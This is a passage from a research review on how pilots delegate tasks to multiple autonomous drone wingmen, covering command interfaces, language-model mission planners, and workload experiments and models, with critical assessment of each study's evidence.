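Their prototype was a ground-based planning screen. To close an enemy airfield, the operator chose "Airfield Denial" and marked four points on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous. According to Miller, the planning software could turn these five selections into a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator with more time could specify details further down the diagram, such as whether the drones should fly in formation. The software offered only choices that were still feasible and reported when it could find no plan, for example because the target was too far away for the fuel on board.

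With plays, the pilot doesn't have to compose the order or work out which aircraft flies where, but does have to remember what each play includes and allows. Calling "reconnoitre" in flight and naming an area is very quick, but it permits any route and any speed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the faster the call, the less precisely the pilot can shape the result. Someone also has to write the plays beforehand, and when none of them fits the situation, the pilot has to go back to slower methods.

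The early versions were far from combat use. The prototypes that Miller describes accepted plans and things to include, but not yet things to avoid, so the pilot could give the example order's "Stay outside that missile's range" only indirectly, say by choosing waypoints that went around it. Miller also names an unsolved problem with orders to drones that are already in the air. A drone in a holding pattern that receives "Airfield Denial" has to skip the takeoff. This is obvious to a human pilot, but the software has to work it out by comparing the play with the current situation.

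### Giving tasks from a fighter cockpit

In Dudek's system the pilot assigns separate tasks, such as "jam this radar" or "search this area", and decides how much of the scheduling to leave to the software. The pilot can let the software choose both the aircraft and the time. The pilot can also name the aircraft, or name it and fix the order of its tasks, or fix the exact moment it must be over the target. The software then builds a schedule for the whole team around those choices, and a timeline shows the pilot which aircraft will do what and when.

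This leaves the pilot with more work than a single order for a goal would. The pilot has to break the mission into tasks, notice when a new one is needed and judge whether the tasks together achieve the purpose. For the example order, that means one reconnaissance task for the sector and a suitable rule or setting for the missile. "Report before engaging" becomes a question on the pilot's display, which drones in this system send when neither their tasks nor their standing rules settle a matter, such as whether to attack an aircraft that may be hostile.

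A second program checks each new task the pilot orders for problems and suggests improvements, even if the drones could carry out the task as it stands. Most decision aids instead propose a solution for the human to approve. Dudek argues for criticism because people who see a proposal first may follow it when it is wrong. But a pilot who has to find a solution before getting any help saves no time on the decision, and must also read the criticism.

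Researchers at the same university have also moved toward broader orders. In *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025), a helicopter pilot selects only the essential settings for several tasks, and the software uses them to generate the behaviour of a mixed team of drones.

Dudek's pilots can enter a task in four ways:

- **Tapping.** The pilot taps an object on the 24-inch map display, picks a task from a wheel-shaped menu and then adjusts any details.
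- **Touch gestures.** The pilot swipes or double-taps. The software works out the type of task from the object, and the drone starts on it straight away, ahead of its other tasks and without a review.
- **Voice.** The pilot names the task and the target aloud, with some manual input.
- **Gaze and buttons.** The pilot looks at an object and presses a button on the stick or throttle, so both hands stay on the controls. The eye tracker locates the pilot's gaze on the map to within about a centimetre, which may not be enough to separate two symbols that lie close together.

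Pilots can access the condition for success and the detailed settings only by tapping. A pilot in a hard turn can therefore use gaze and a button to send a drone to look at something, but not to specify "every 15 minutes". After testing with German fighter pilots, Dudek concluded that a cockpit should offer several methods, because the best one depends heavily on the situation.

### Taking over a single aircraft

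Sometimes the pilot will want something from one drone that the group order doesn't cover. For example, one of the four might pass a truck under camouflage netting, and the pilot might want to see it from the west, where the netting is open. The least disruptive way to do this is to give that drone its own task, with a viewing direction. The pilot could also set waypoints for it or, if the interface permits, steer it by hand.

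The designer decides how detailed the pilot's orders can be. Miller and colleagues distinguish the lowest level at which a person can or would want to give orders from the lowest level at which the software has to reason. One system might let a pilot set a drone's speed, while in another the most detailed order might be "move to this position". In both, the software controls flaps and trim. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue that an interface should aim for all the flexibility that a supervisor has with human subordinates.

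When the pilot takes over one drone, the software must redivide the sector among the other three and route them around an aircraft whose path it no longer controls. The pilot is busy steering and has little attention for anything else. After seeing enough of the truck, the pilot must release the drone so it can rejoin the group. If the pilot forgets, the sector is left with three drones instead of four. Someone also has to keep track of which drones the pilot is steering and which the software is steering, which is unnecessary when the pilot steers all of them or none.

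In *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016) say that an interface for this needs observability, so that the person can see what the automation is doing and where it is heading, and directability, so that the person can use that knowledge to redirect it. They also warn of a double bind in which a person is held responsible for a team's failures while the automation has the authority to act. Being able to take over one drone helps with this only if the pilot notices in time that something is wrong.

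### Choosing between whole plans

In another approach, the software plans for all the aircraft at once and the pilot picks from the results. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, designed a fighter display of this kind at the German Aerospace Center, with advice from fighter pilots. A plan for eight drones has too many properties to fit on a screen that a pilot can read at a glance, which is the problem they address.

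Their solution arranges the properties in levels. The top level is a single figure, the expected chance that the mission will succeed. The second level has two figures, one for how well the plan meets the objectives and one for risk. Small icons on the third level show where a problem lies, for example in the timing or the danger to the drones. An icon is grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot can tap an icon to see the underlying details, such as a timetable of every drone's tasks.

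In one example, the drones are about to strike an airfield when a missile launcher appears near the runway. The expected success of the current plan drops and two icons turn red. The software works out two alternatives and shows them beside the current plan in the same format. The map shows which drone would attack which target under each. One alternative might destroy more targets but lose more drones, and the pilot decides whether destroying targets or keeping drones matters more.

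This spares the pilot from defining priorities in advance, because the pilot expresses them by choosing a plan. But the pilot has to choose at a bad moment, just after a new threat has appeared, and the choice depends on the percentages. In another example from the same paper, a plan with 60% compliance and 80% risk has a 40% chance of success. Those figures have to come from assumptions about the enemy, such as how good the launcher's crew is, and a pilot with only a few seconds can't check them. If both plans rest on the same wrong assumption, comparing them won't reveal it. Earlier simulator studies found that airline and drone pilots could read displays with this kind of icon accurately, but Ernst and colleagues have yet to evaluate the fighter version with pilots.

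### Turning a sentence into a plan

Language models let the pilot write or say what they want instead of using menus and plays. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a request such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire" and plans routes for up to five drones.

A language model first works out what kinds of place are worth inspecting. A model that can interpret images then finds them on an aerial map and marks up to 15 points. A building gets one point in the middle. A lake or forest gets several points spread across it, because a drone that visited only the centre would miss most of the area. Ordinary software assigns each point, starting with the farthest, to the drone whose round trip would remain shortest. The operator sees the points on the map before the drones leave. During the flight, a small model on each drone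 checks the camera images and reports those that seem to show the incident.

Sautenkov and colleagues kept the route calculations away from the language model. In an early version, the model wrote the code for these calculations, and one model rescaled the coordinates without notice, which shifted every route.

In simulation, the drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. The operator didn't have to type more when there were more drones, but had to check images instead, 37 in a typical mission. In the forest-fire missions, typically only 57% of the images showed the fire, which for 37 images would mean about 16 false alarms. In five of the 11 failed missions, the image model had put no point near the incident. An operator checking the map would find this hard to catch, because they would have to notice that one point was missing from a map full of sensible ones.

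The tests involved no human operators, so nobody has yet measured whether people can do this. The requests were also simpler than a military order. Each was a fixed sentence that named no location, so the tests don't show how the system would handle "stay outside that missile's range".

*GURU*, which reports simulations with teams of 200 aircraft, describes a safeguard for such limits. The language model only translates the order into a fixed format. A separate set of rules checks each important action against hard limits and can refuse it, and validated algorithms make the final decision. In the example, the model would turn the words into a circle around the launcher, and the rules would block any route that crossed it. But if the model picked the wrong launcher, the rules would not keep the drones away from the one the pilot meant. The pilot therefore has to check the translation, ideally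 by seeing the circle on the map, as well as how the drones carry out the order.

### Acting on intent without an order

A human wingman often acts before anyone asks. If the leader turns towards a radar and switches on a jammer, the wingman can guess that an attack is coming and move into position. Some researchers want drones to do the same by comparing what the pilot does with a model of what pilots in that situation usually want.

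This would let the pilot give fewer orders, and it could keep a team working together when orders can't get through. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte point out that jamming is an integral part of war and that nobody can guarantee a permanent link. But the same action can have several meanings. A pilot who turns away from the sector may be retreating, avoiding a missile or making room for the drones, and each calls for a different response. Pilots may also want different things in the same situation. If a drone loses its link over the sector, one pilot may want it to continue searching, another may want it to fly home, and a third might prefer to destroy it before the enemy can capture its data.

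A pilot with such wingmen gives fewer orders but has to keep checking what the software has inferred. The pilot may also have to avoid manoeuvres that the drones could misread. Plans and procedures agreed before takeoff reduce the guesswork, because the software can start by assuming that the pilot is following them and look for deviations. An inference leaves no record of what the pilot asked for, so it is a poor basis for a decision about weapons.

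### Why commander's intent is harder to give to software

Armed forces have long had a way of ordering goals instead of actions, called commander's intent. A commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should produce, so that subordinates can improvise when the plan fails or they lose contact. Voshell and colleagues propose an organisation for mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft in which leaders may pass authority down as long as they stay within the commander's intent and their own authority.

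Giving several aircraft a goal looks much like command by intent, but the two rely on different things. A short order to a human works because the recipient already knows most of what the commander means. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls this shared background the "backplane" and illustrates it with football. A captain who calls a long pass doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, even though shooting them might help the pass succeed. The players know this rule from the society they live in, and football's rule books generally don't mention it.

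In the example, a human wingman who saw a column of tanks just outside the sector would report it, because finding things like that was presumably the reason for watching the sector. Software instructed to see every part of the sector every 15 minutes could follow its instructions perfectly without reporting the tanks. The wingman would also know from training whether "report before engaging" still applies when someone is shooting at him, while a drone needs a rule for that situation, which someone has to think of in advance.

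Drones do have a little of this background. Miller notes that existing control systems already fly an aircraft to an agreed point when it loses its link, and raise an alert when fuel runs low. He proposes connecting such rules to the orders, so that the software would warn the pilot before starting a play that would use up the fuel reserve. The warning is modelled on a subordinate who answers a dangerous order with "I can do that but I may not come back" and asks for confirmation.

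Every such question also takes some of the pilot's attention, so designers can't make up for missing background just by having the drones ask more. They can write more of that background into standing rules, but Miller expects combining explicit orders with background rules to produce surprises in any system of even moderate complexity. The pilot then has to know these rules, including those somebody else wrote, to predict what four drones will do with a one-line order.

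## Laboratory experiments that vary the number of aircraft

The fan-out formulas predict that a person who directs more and more aircraft will eventually keep some of them waiting. Experimenters can check this by giving the same people the same job with different numbers of aircraft.

### Three drones or five

An early test of this kind took place at the US Air Force Academy, where Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, had 24 cadets supervise simulated drones from a desk. Each cadet did one eight-minute trial with three drones and another with five, in varying order. The cadets had five jobs, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

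- identify unknown aircraft by clicking on them and typing a code word
- accept or reject the computer's changes to the drones' routes
- mark enemy tanks in the drones' photographs
- respond to a warning light within ten seconds
- count the military symbols on the map and recall them afterwards

Everyone had to do all the tasks perfectly in practice before starting the real trials.

The cadets marked 92% of the tanks whether they had three drones or five. But with five, they took 11.9 seconds instead of 8.5 to identify an unknown aircraft, and 7.7 seconds instead of 6.1 to decide about a new route. They dealt with 71% of the warning lights instead of 91%, and their workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

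Unknown aircraft were the top priority, yet responses to them slowed by 40%, so ranking the jobs didn't prevent delays in the most important one. The score for tanks probably held up because the photographs waited in a queue. A cadet who reached one late could still mark every tank in it, whereas a late response to the warning light counted as a miss. A pilot with too many wingmen might likewise do well at jobs that can wait and fail at those with a deadline.

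An earlier experiment on the same simulator compared two drones with four and found no significant difference, except in combination with other variables. The work may become hard only at around five drones, or the earlier experiment may have missed a smaller effect, and the two results are consistent with either explanation.

### Working drone pilots with up to five aircraft

Monk, Rorie and colleagues ran a longer test at NASA with 15 active-duty drone pilots, reported in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Each pilot flew three 40-minute trials, with one, three and five simulated drones, again in varying order. The pilots sent each drone to circle over a target area for four or five minutes, timed this with an on-screen stopwatch, and then sent it to the next area. They also had to avoid other air traffic, helped by a system that sounded an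 alarm and showed which headings and heights were safe.

| Average result | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions per drone | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Unnecessary circling after each mission | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Conflicts in which a drone came too close to other traffic | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

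Three drones did about three times as much work as one. Two more drones added only 3.4 missions, or 1.7 each, little more than half of what each of the first three achieved. Much of this drop came from drones that had finished their job and kept circling until the pilot sent them somewhere else. Over all missions, this circling took up about 2% of flying time with one drone, 10% with three and 23% with five.

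The pilots were much better at avoiding traffic, probably because an alarm warned them of it. No alarm sounded when a drone had circled for long enough, or when it was safe to return to its route, so the pilot had to remember or happen to notice. Cummings and Mitchell had found similar unnoticed waiting in their strike simulation. When only one drone was in danger, the pilots' response times didn't depend significantly on how many drones they had. When two were in danger at once, the pilots usually dealt first with the drone already selected on the traffic display, after about 17 seconds, and reached the other after 28 to 30 seconds. Some didn't notice the second threat until its alarm became more urgent.

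Every trial contained six planned conflicts, however many drones the pilot had, whereas five real drones on separate routes would probably meet more traffic than one. The good safety record therefore shows that pilots with five drones can still respond to an occasional alarm, but not that five drones are as safe as one.

The pilots said that three drones were about the most they could manage comfortably. But they were doing by hand a job that simple software could do. They asked for software that would let them enter all the routes and circling times in advance and would automatically switch the display to a drone in danger. Their limit therefore depends at least partly on the control station.

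### How quickly pilots find their drones

A pilot may respond slowly because they have lost track of the drones or because they are busy. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tried to distinguish the two by tracking pilots' eyes. They reasoned that a pilot who knows where a drone is will look straight at it, while one who doesn't will have to search.

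Five professional military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 helicopter flight hours, sat in a helicopter simulator in Munich but didn't have to fly it. Instructions on a side screen told them which task to give which drone, such as attacking a target, and the pilots assigned these tasks on a large central map. Occasionally the instruction was to look at one of their drones, and the researchers measured the time from when the pilot's eyes left the side screen until they settled on the drone. The targets and waypoints were numbered around a circle like the hours on a clock, so the pilots didn't have to memorise the layout.

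| Drones | Measured times | Median time to find the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 seconds |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 seconds |

None of the differences in times between numbers of drones was statistically significant, and the median time with four drones was almost as short as with two. The data therefore don't support the conclusion Shillig and colleagues draw from the slower times with three drones, that pilots can keep track of far fewer objects than the five to seven the team had expected. The times varied more with six or seven drones, which would fit with pilots sometimes knowing where a drone was and sometimes having to search, but 59 measurements from five people aren't enough to establish that either.

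Every pilot also began with one drone and received the others gradually, so pilots had the most practice when they had the most drones. If practice made them faster, it would have hidden some of the effect of the extra drones. Shillig and colleagues blame poor training for several very slow responses with two drones, and say that the change from two to three drones would be significant without those responses. But removing slow responses from only the two-drone condition, after seeing the results, would favour the conclusion they had already drawn.

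The recordings of where the pilots looked are more informative than the times. When pilots knew where a drone was, they looked close to it almost at once. When they were less sure, they often looked at the wrong drone first, commonly one they had just been using, before correcting themselves. In the worst cases, their eyes wandered across the map. In one such search, a pilot looked near three wrong places before finding the drone, yet took only half a second, about the median time with two drones. Time alone is therefore a poor test of whether a pilot remembers where a drone is. Mistaking one drone for another could also matter more in combat than a fraction of a second's delay, because the pilot might give an order to the wrong aircraft.

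### Formations that grow and shrink

In the experiments so far, the number of drones stayed the same throughout a trial or only went up. But a fighter pilot may lose a wingman or take over two from someone else. Hunt and colleagues set out to test whether workload depends on how many drones a person was watching just before. Psychologists call the lasting effect of earlier demands "workload history."

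Hunt and colleagues recruited volunteers online for two studies. Each clip lasted seven seconds and showed a flock of red, blue, green and yellow drones crossing the screen. One drone disappeared after two to four seconds. The volunteers named its colour, then rated their workload from one to seven. In the first study, 16 people watched between four and 20 drones, and each clip had two more drones than the last, two fewer or the same number. In the second, 18 people watched between eight and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 between clips. The researchers then compared ratings for the same number of drones after different clips, such as ten drones after a clip with 12 and ten drones after a clip with ten.

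After an increase of two aircraft, workload ratings were the same as or lower than those for an unchanged flock of the same size, and after a decrease of two they were the same or higher. Several volunteers said that a smaller flock was a relief, but they were comparing it with the larger flock they had just watched, while the researchers were comparing it with an equally small flock that followed another small one. Changes of four had a similar but weaker effect, especially for decreases. With changes of eight or more, the differences disappeared.

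Adding or removing two or four aircraft made no clear difference to accuracy, but people were less accurate after an increase of eight and more accurate after a decrease of eight. They did not rate their workload any higher after the large increases, so a researcher who collected only ratings would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Hunt and colleagues show standard errors on their graphs but report no significance tests. In the first study, each kind of change (such as from ten drones to 12) rests on 64 answers, four from each person. If about half the answers were right, the standard error would be roughly six percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy. The second study has six possible changes of eight drones, three up and three down, and accuracy fell after all three increases and rose after all three decreases. If the change made no difference,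 this pattern would occur by chance about once in 64 times. The result is encouraging, but Hunt and colleagues hadn't predicted it and had examined several sizes of change, so somebody should repeat the test before designers rely on the result.

Habit may also explain the ratings. A person who has just rated the workload with 12 drones as five may give the same rating for ten, even if directing ten took no more effort than usual. If the number of drones changed a lot, people would notice and reconsider their rating, so the effect would disappear, as it did.

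Hunt and colleagues explain the disappearance by a mental "reset", in which a large change shocks people out of the effect of the previous clip. They present this as a confirmed prediction, but in their April 2026 preprint they had hypothesized that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level. The ratings moved closer to that level instead, and in the version published in July, they predicted this result. They may simply have corrected a badly worded hypothesis, since the preprint's summary already mentioned a reset. Even so, it is safer to treat the reset as an idea to test in a new experiment.

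They also advise designers to increase the number of drones in small steps. This has little downside and seems sensible even on this evidence. A pilot taking over four drones, for example, could receive them one or two at a time. They also suggest using large changes deliberately, to shock operators out of any leftover workload. This would be a bad idea in a fighter, since it was the large increases that made people less accurate. A large decrease, as they define it, would mean taking away eight drones, which is impossible when the pilot has only four.

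The change of scale also complicates the first finding. Losing one of four wingmen removes only one aircraft but a quarter of the force, and the studies don't show whether the number or the proportion matters. The earlier period of workload also lasted only seven seconds, so the results can't show how a pilot feels after ten minutes of high workload.

Watching a swarm may also be a different task from keeping track of individual wingmen. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* explains that people tend to see more than three or four objects as a group, and can quickly judge the group's average movement. That helps when all the drones fly the same way, as they did in the clips, but much less when one wingman is jamming a radar, another is searching a road and a third is flying home.

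### Why these limits don't carry over to wingmen

The Academy and NASA experiments are good evidence that adding aircraft caused the slower responses and the wasted time, because the same people worked with each number of aircraft and the order varied. But experiments differ in what else increases with the number of aircraft. Monk and colleagues kept the number of traffic conflicts the same. In the building-inspection experiment by Xu and colleagues, the number of satellite-navigation faults rose in proportion to the number of drones, and a drone with a fault stopped until the pilot dealt with it. The higher workload with 15 drones therefore came from having more faults to fix as well as more drones to watch. Letting faults increase with the number of drones is more realistic, but the limit would probably have been different with more reliable drones.

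People also change how they work when they have more drones. With five, one pilot in Xu and colleagues' experiment rearranged the routes so that the drones finished the smaller buildings first. With a large fleet, the same pilot stopped trying to improve the plan and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. The average number of points inspected per drone barely changed between five drones (39.6) and ten (38.2), but fell to 32.1 with 15. These averages are rough, because the experiment had only six pilots and no significance tests. One pilot would be comfortable with five drones, thought ten was "pushing it" and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Whether 15 is too many depends on whether the mission needs someone to keep improving the plan or just to handle faults.

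Aerospace America describes research at NASA's Langley centre in which operators looked at static mock-ups of a screen with ten vehicles and worried that they couldn't pay enough attention to all of them. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would change the task fundamentally and probably require a new interface. A consultant who heard them present the work took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem, and welcomed this as the first practical ratio for remote supervision. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more careful, saying that the number depends on what the operator has to do and that the results may not apply to every kind of drone operation. He is surely right, because people's reactions to a still picture of one crowded screen can't show how many aircraft they could supervise with a better one.

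Workload doesn't have to rise with the number of robots. Pendleton, in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, found that it stayed stable as a robot swarm grew, but changed with how the operator interacted with the swarm. Researchers have also compared trained operators supervising 25 to 30 delivery drones with others supervising 80 to 100. Nobody could handle either number with the jobs the cadets had.

Autonomous wingmen might let a pilot direct more aircraft than these experiments suggest, because their software would do much of what the NASA pilots did by hand. But other differences suggest that a pilot could direct fewer. Nobody in these experiments had to fly an aircraft while supervising the drones, and nobody was under attack. Hunt and colleagues' volunteers watched but gave no orders. The longest trial lasted 40 minutes, too short to show what happens to a pilot's attention on a mission of several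 hours. The cadets worked in a quiet room with drones that never broke down. Nelson and colleagues suspected that two or three drones might be the most one supervisor should have if one caught fire or was hit by a missile, but they didn't test this.

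## Fighter cockpit simulators and computer models of workload

Flight simulators let experimenters add the task of flying a fighter, which the desk experiments left out. The pilot flies while directing the drones, so experimenters can see which task suffers.

### Flying in formation with something else to do

McMullen and Grass (2013), in *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, measured how supervising UAVs affects a pilot's formation flying. They recruited 34 fighter aviators at a US naval air station and tested them in the F-18 simulators they already trained in. The main task was to follow a computer-controlled leader, keeping the two cockpits about 80 feet (24 metres) apart, while the leader made three turns to intercept two enemy aircraft. Pilots wouldn't normally fly so close together on such a mission, but the researchers wanted a task in which a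 short lapse of attention would soon change the distance.

Each aviator flew for five minutes with nothing else to do, then for five minutes with each of two extra tasks, in random order. In one task, which F-18 crews practise regularly, the aviator wrote down a tank's coordinates from the radio, entered them into the mission computer, read them back and found the tank with the targeting pod's camera.

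In the other task, the aviator used a tablet fixed to the left side of the cockpit to direct six drones and remove a missile threat. The aviator sent two reconnaissance drones to four sites, studied the pictures they took, found the missile launchers and sent attack drones to destroy them. The enemy always shot down the first two attack drones, so the aviator had to notice the losses and send others. About three quarters of the aviators destroyed all the targets.

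| Average for 33 aviators | Formation only | With the targeting pod | With six drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the leader | 166 feet | 238 feet | 281 feet |
| Variation in that distance during a flight (standard deviation) | 75 feet | 100 feet | 129 feet |

Almost everyone flew less accurately with an extra task. Of the 33 aviators whose results McMullen and Grass analysed, 29 were further from the leader with the pod than without it, and 31 were further away with the drones. The flight without an extra task always came first, so practice should have improved the later flights.

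The difference between the pod and the drones is statistically significant but less convincing, because 70% of it comes from three aviators who averaged more than 600 feet from the leader while directing drones. The other 30 averaged only 14 feet farther away with the drones than with the pod, and 12 of the 33 flew closer with the drones. The drones may have overwhelmed a few aviators and made little difference to the rest.

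The aviators rated the workload of the two extra tasks about the same, and only one called the drone task "challenging", although three had fallen far behind. The aviators had between 400 and 3,200 flying hours, and those with more hours stayed only slightly closer.

In McMullen and Grass's experiment, the aviators already knew how to use the pod but had only just learned to use the tablet, so practice might remove any difference between the two tasks. The tablet also required at least 36 actions in five minutes, or about one every eight seconds, because the aviator had to direct each drone individually. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an aviator manages drones one by one, but provides little evidence about command by intent.

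The measurements also had problems. When McMullen and Grass replayed the flights to measure the distances, the leader seemed to jump around, so they smoothed the data, choosing a cut-off for each flight by judgement. Most of the differences were significant even without smoothing. McMullen and Grass also excluded the 34th aviator, who averaged about 700 feet from the leader during the extra tasks, concluding that this person had ignored the instruction to stay close. But an aviator overwhelmed by the extra tasks would also fall behind, so the exclusion may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

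### Three drones against four enemy aircraft

In the US Air Force's Autonomy for Air Combat Missions study, the drones could do more on their own and the pilot had to fight a battle. After some training, nine experienced former military pilots each flew four missions in a virtual cockpit. In each mission, described by Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) in *Reshaping Airpower*, the pilot had a fighter and three drones, and had ten minutes to destroy four enemy aircraft before a bomber arrived and came within their reach. A mission ended early if the pilot destroyed all four enemy aircraft, lost all three drones or was killed.

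The pilots gave their orders by voice. Some were as simple as "turn left", while others, such as "attack target", left the drone to work out how. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, used video of the flights to count them:

| Kind of order | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a target | 249 | 47% |
| Fly in formation, or move relative to a target | 100 | 19% |
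| Steer, or fly to a waypoint | 186 | 35% |

This is about 15 orders per mission, or one every 35 seconds. The drones could carry out an attack by themselves, yet the pilots used more than a third of their orders to tell them where to fly. The pilots had to repeat 12% of their orders, and the drones declined about 2%.

The drones fought much better than the pilots. When a drone met an enemy aircraft, it destroyed the enemy 55% of the time and was destroyed 4% of the time. When the pilots fought in their own aircraft, they destroyed the enemy 11% of the time and died 24% of the time. The difference may reflect the simulation more than air combat, since the pilots were new to this virtual cockpit.

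The pilots also rated their workload on NASA-TLX, the six-scale questionnaire. Andrews didn't use these ratings to test the workload predictions described below, because all the data came from one condition, with three drones, and there was no easier or harder condition to compare it with.

### Adding up the demands of several tasks

Andrews used IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), a program developed with US Army funding, to build a computer model of the pilot's work based on the flights. IMPRINT draws on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have several separate pools of mental resources. You can watch a crowd while listening to music, because the two activities use different pools, but you can't follow two conversations at once.

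To build a model, the user lists every task in the mission, along with what starts it and how long it takes. The user also rates each task's demands on the person, up to a maximum of seven, in each of seven channels: vision, hearing, thinking, fine hand movements, larger body movements, speech and touch. The program then simulates the mission many times, randomly varying how long tasks take and how each encounter ends. At every moment, it adds up the ratings of all the tasks in progress.

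Suppose a pilot is flying towards a target while also watching a drone carry out a steering order. Experts who had worked on the simulator gave Andrews these ratings:

| Channel | Flying to the target | Watching the drone | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4.4 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Thinking | 13.6 | 6.8 | 20.4 |
| Fine hand movements | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Touch | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 22.6 | 11.8 | 34.4 |

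The two tasks together have a visual demand of 9.4 on a scale that stops at seven, so the pilot has to look away from one of them or do both badly. Cognitive demand exceeds the limit even for flying by itself, but only because the model counts it twice, 6.8 for reading the display and 6.8 for moving the stick.

The total of 34.4 doesn't show that the two tasks both need the pilot's eyes at once. It is far below 60, which Andrews treats as the point of overload. If a voice reported the drone's progress instead, and listening to it rated 5.0 for hearing, the total would be the same, but the tasks would no longer compete for the pilot's eyes. A designer therefore needs to check the channels separately, but Andrews reports workload results as totals.

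An average can also hide a collision between tasks. If the flight to the target lasts 60 seconds and the pilot watches the drone for 20 of them, workload is 22.6 for 40 seconds and 34.4 for 20. The time-weighted average is only 26.5.

### What the model predicts

When Andrews and colleagues ran the model, average workload was 33.8 for a pilot fighting alone and 42.3 for one who also had three drones. In a typical run, workload peaked at 47 without the drones and 61 with them.

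Workload passed 60 twice in that run, both times when a radio call came in. A call adds 9.6 points (3.0 for hearing, 4.6 for thinking and 2.0 for speech). In a quiet phase, with workload at about 41, a call raises it only to 51, but during an attack the same call can push it past 60. This is probably the model's most useful result, because it identifies a combination of tasks that a designer can try to prevent, for example by holding back less urgent calls during an attack. Andrews and colleagues expect more radio traffic in real operations and suggest relieving the pilot of some of it.

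An average of 1.6 of the four enemy aircraft survived when the pilot had drones, and 3.8 when the pilot flew alone. This compares four aircraft with one, so it doesn't show whether drones are better or worse than crewed wingmen.

Andrews then changed the kind of order the pilot gave:

| What the pilot does | Time to give an order | Average workload | Enemy aircraft surviving, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
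| Fights alone | none | 33.8 | 3.8 |
| Fights, and steers the drones | 40 seconds | 43.2 | 2.5 |
| Fights, and gives the drones orders such as "form up" or "intercept" | 10 seconds | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| Fights, and orders the drones to attack | 5 seconds | 42.2 | 1.4 |
| Stays out of the fight, and gives the drones a mixture of orders | varies | 19.8 | 1.9 |

Steering takes 40 seconds because the pilot needs several simple orders to bring about one attack. Cutting this time to five seconds barely reduces workload because, in the model, the pilot then watches the drones carry out the order, which takes about 100 seconds on average for an attack. The experts rated this watching at 11.8 for steering and 10.8 for an attack, and the predicted averages also differ by one point. Because the pilot is assumed to keep watching, the model can't show whether higher-level orders free a pilot's attention. The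 improvement in enemy losses depends on another assumption, that the drones fight about as well under a general order as under a detailed one.

Andrews recommends drones that can accept all three kinds of order, partly because workload was so low in the last row of the table. But the pilot in that row also stayed out of the fight. In the comparison with and without drones, where the pilot mixed the three kinds of order and also fought, average workload was 42.3. That is no lower than with attack orders alone, so the large reduction came from not fighting. Andrews's better argument for the mixture is that it leaves the pilot enough control to anticipate what the drones will do.

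By these figures, fighting adds more than 22 points to the pilot's workload, and directing three drones adds between eight and nine. A pilot who could stay behind the drones would have much more attention for them. Letting software fly the fighter too would also free attention, but it would give the pilot one more machine to supervise. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines this arrangement, in which the pilot has to divide attention between checking that the software is flying safely and doing other work.

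### How far to trust the numbers

Andrews checked the model by comparing 1,000 simulated missions with the 36 that the pilots had flown. The percentages of missions ending with none, one, two or more survivors differed by an average of about one percentage point for the drones and six for the enemy aircraft. The simulated missions lasted 9.4 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 for the pilots' missions. Andrews regards this difference as insignificant because the 99% confidence intervals overlap. The more usual 95% interval around the pilots' average would exclude the model's average.

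Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because Andrews had taken the model's probabilities and many of its task times from the same 36 missions. A stronger test would be to predict the results of missions not used to build the model, perhaps with five drones or a different enemy.

The check also covered only survivors and time. Nobody compared the predicted workload with what the pilots felt, or tested whether their performance declined at a workload of 60. That limit comes from earlier models of other systems, including one of Predator drones flown from the ground. According to Andrews, that model predicted low workload for a pilot with one or two Predators on a quiet mission, and an unmanageable workload with three or more when the mission was busy. The limit may not apply to a fighter pilot, especially since the total depends on how finely the modeller divides the work. If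 Andrews had counted the thinking in the flying task once instead of twice, every total that included it would have been 6.8 points lower, and the peak would have been about 54 instead of 61.

The model also assumes that all pilots are equally skilled, that they send the drones ahead before joining the fight, and that nothing unexpected happens. It omits the physical strain of hard turns and some of the looking around pilots do to keep track of the situation. Andrews and colleagues say including these would probably have raised workload further.

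A model like this is still useful early in a design, when there is no cockpit to test. Lampazzi and Pankok (2022), in *Task Analysis and Predictive Workload Modeling for Autonomous Aircraft*, describe using IMPRINT to help decide which tasks to give to the software and which to leave to the human. For that purpose, identifying the busiest moments matters more than getting the workload totals right. Setting a limit on the number of drones would require accurate totals and a tested overload threshold.

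### Calling a play with busy hands

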